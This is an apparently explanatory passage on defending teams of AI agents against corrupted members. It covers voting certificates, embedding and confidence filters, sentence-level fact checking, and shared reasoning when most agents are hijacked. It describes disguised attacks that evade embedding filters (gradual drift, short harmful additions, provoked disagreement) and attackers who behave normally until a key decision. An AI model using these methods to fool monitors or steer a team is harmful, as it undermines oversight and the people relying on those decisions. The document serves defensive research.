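An agent can safely read more messages at a time if it removes corrupted ones before voting. In the team of 30, each agent receives 29 messages, three of them corrupted. Sun and colleagues calculate that correctly removing one corrupted message raises the largest safe k from five to eight. The table also shows what happens if the agent removes an honest message by mistake.

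| Message removed | Messages left | Corrupted messages left | Largest k | Clean share at k = 5 | Clean share at k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 3 | 5 | 55.4% | 36.4% |
| One corrupted | 28 | 2 | 8 | 66.9% | 50.3% |
| One honest | 28 | 3 | 5 | 54.1% | 34.8% |

After removing a message, the agent has 28 left whether that message was honest or corrupted, so it cannot tell which row applies. If it moves to k = 8 after removing an honest message, about 65 per cent of the subsets are contaminated and the attacker can set the median. The agent gets no warning, because its calculation still shows a clean majority.

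To keep the guarantee, the agent must lower n but not C, and keep k at 5. The filter may still improve decisions in practice, but it then slightly weakens the certificate. The guarantee still holds if the agent removes three honest messages. If it removes four, the clean share at k = 5 falls to 49.6 per cent and the guarantee for the median no longer holds.

An unchanged-action certificate needs a further correction because the attacker may be able to influence which honest messages the filter removes. Suppose the payments agent reads its nine reports one at a time, and seven originally favour payment. Corrupting two reports can narrow the vote from 7–2 to 5–4, but payment still wins. If the attacker also makes the filter remove an honest report that favours payment, the vote is tied at 4–4.

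The agent may lower C after removing a message only if it has proof that the message was corrupted. For example, if honest software signs exactly one report per case, two different signed reports from one sender for the same case prove that something is wrong with that sender. Unusual content is grounds for suspicion, but it is not enough to lower C.

Sun and colleagues tested a filter for their reinforcement-learning agents based on each message's effect. The agent chooses an action from each message alone and measures how far that action lies from the median. Over 20 episodes with two hijacked senders and six honest ones, the hijacked senders' messages led to clearly larger deviations on average. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that accurate detection is not guaranteed. An attacker could also behave normally until an important decision, so a sender's good record does not justify a smaller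 C.

### Filters that look for unusual text

Many filters for language-model teams flag messages whose embeddings differ from those of honest messages. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, ICML 2026) proves a limit on such filters. Suppose a filter gives each embedding a score and accepts scores of zero or more. If every honest message scores at least γ, and the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, the filter must accept every embedding within γ/L of an honest one. Training on obvious attacks can increase γ, which widens this region.

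Zhang and colleagues used three kinds of attack to test whether a harmful message can fit inside the region, which the theorem does not prove. In the first, the attacker's messages move gradually towards the wrong answer. The second adds a short harmful passage to mostly honest reasoning. The third provokes disagreement among the honest agents, which makes outliers harder to spot. Messages from the second attack had an average distance of 0.156 from honest ones, slightly less than the 0.162 between two honest messages that supported different answers.

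The table shows accuracy on general-knowledge questions for teams of Llama-3.1-8B agents. G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN are two existing filters based on embeddings.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN | Confidence filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% | 68.0% |
| Obvious attack | 21.4% | 42.4% | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| Gradual drift | 36.6% | 43.4% | 32.6% | 62.8% |
| Short harmful addition | 39.6% | 30.2% | 30.2% | 48.6% |
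| Provoked disagreement | 40.2% | 44.2% | 35.0% | 46.8% |

Both existing filters helped against the obvious attack, but GUARDIAN did worse than no defence against all three disguised attacks. Zhang and colleagues say such filters may remove honest messages or miss the attacker. The results varied by task and model. With Qwen3-4B on school mathematics, for instance, both filters raised accuracy under the disguised attacks from 80.6 per cent to between 87 and 90 per cent.

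Zhang and colleagues' own method, the confidence filter, blocks or gives less weight to messages that the sending model wrote with low confidence. It did best in these tests, but confidence becomes a less useful signal as honest agents repeat the attacker's claims. Without early blocking, the measure of how well confidence separated attackers from honest agents fell from 0.83 to 0.55 in three rounds. The method also requires trustworthy token probabilities from each sender's model, which a fully captured agent need not provide.

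A filter can check facts instead of style. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence in which a language model checks every sentence, corrects false ones, and excludes suspected agents from the final vote. The paper tests it against malicious agents that read one another's messages and then either support an ally's argument or add a new one. Without a defence, accuracy averaged over three models and three sets of questions was 35.7 per cent when the malicious agents worked independently and 30.3 per cent when they cooperated. The defence raised accuracy against cooperating agents to 69.6 per cent.

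The certificates already assume that corrupted messages support one another, so cooperation between attackers does not raise C. But testing an uncertified defence against independent attackers can make it look stronger than it is. Luo and colleagues' checker also needs the relevant facts. It can recognise a false statement about chemistry, but it cannot verify whether a particular parcel arrived without the delivery record.

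### When most agents are corrupted

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) looks for a way to reach the right answer even when the attacker controls most of the team. Counting final answers cannot do this, because the counts look the same whether the majority is honest or corrupted. The paper proves this for any rule that treats all agents alike and all answers alike, and that usually succeeds when most agents are honest.

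The paper's proposed method lets agents influence one another before they reach an answer. Five agents take turns extending a shared piece of reasoning by up to 100 tokens. An honest agent can correct an error, and the next agent continues from the corrected text. The team produces five such texts and votes on their answers.

In the main experiments, corrupted agents received a private instruction to favour one wrong answer. When three or four of the five agents were corrupted, the method was on average 25.1 points more accurate than a majority vote over separate answers. With Llama-3.3-70B and three corrupted agents, accuracy at tracking shuffled objects rose from 0.8 to 89.1 per cent. When one or two agents were corrupted, the average difference was only 0.1 points, but in one test with two corrupted agents, the method was 17.1 points less accurate than the vote.

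These gains depend on corrupted agents still responding to good arguments. The main instruction only expressed confidence in the wrong answer, and some models often ignored it. Even when all five Llama-4-Scout agents received it, a majority vote solved 80.5 per cent of the simplest logic problems. Stronger wording produced a similar pattern of failure and recovery, though the size of the gain depended on the model. An attacker who writes a hijacked agent's messages directly could ignore the other agents' arguments.

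The paper also gives a condition under which the shared reasoning improves on average. Suppose an honest turn improves it by at least R on average, and a corrupted turn worsens it by at most D on average. Two honest agents then outweigh three corrupted ones if 2R > 3D. In a pilot with 32 questions, each honest turn raised the log-odds of the right answer over the attacker's answer by 0.352 on average, and each corrupted turn lowered them by 0.047. The net gain per round was about 0.56.

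This supports the explanation but does not certify the method. The values of R and D must hold for every reasoning state the condition covers, but the pilot measured averages for one model and one kind of attack. A different attacker could make D much larger. AME's proof cannot certify the method either, because all five agents contribute to each shared text, so one corrupted agent can contaminate every vote.
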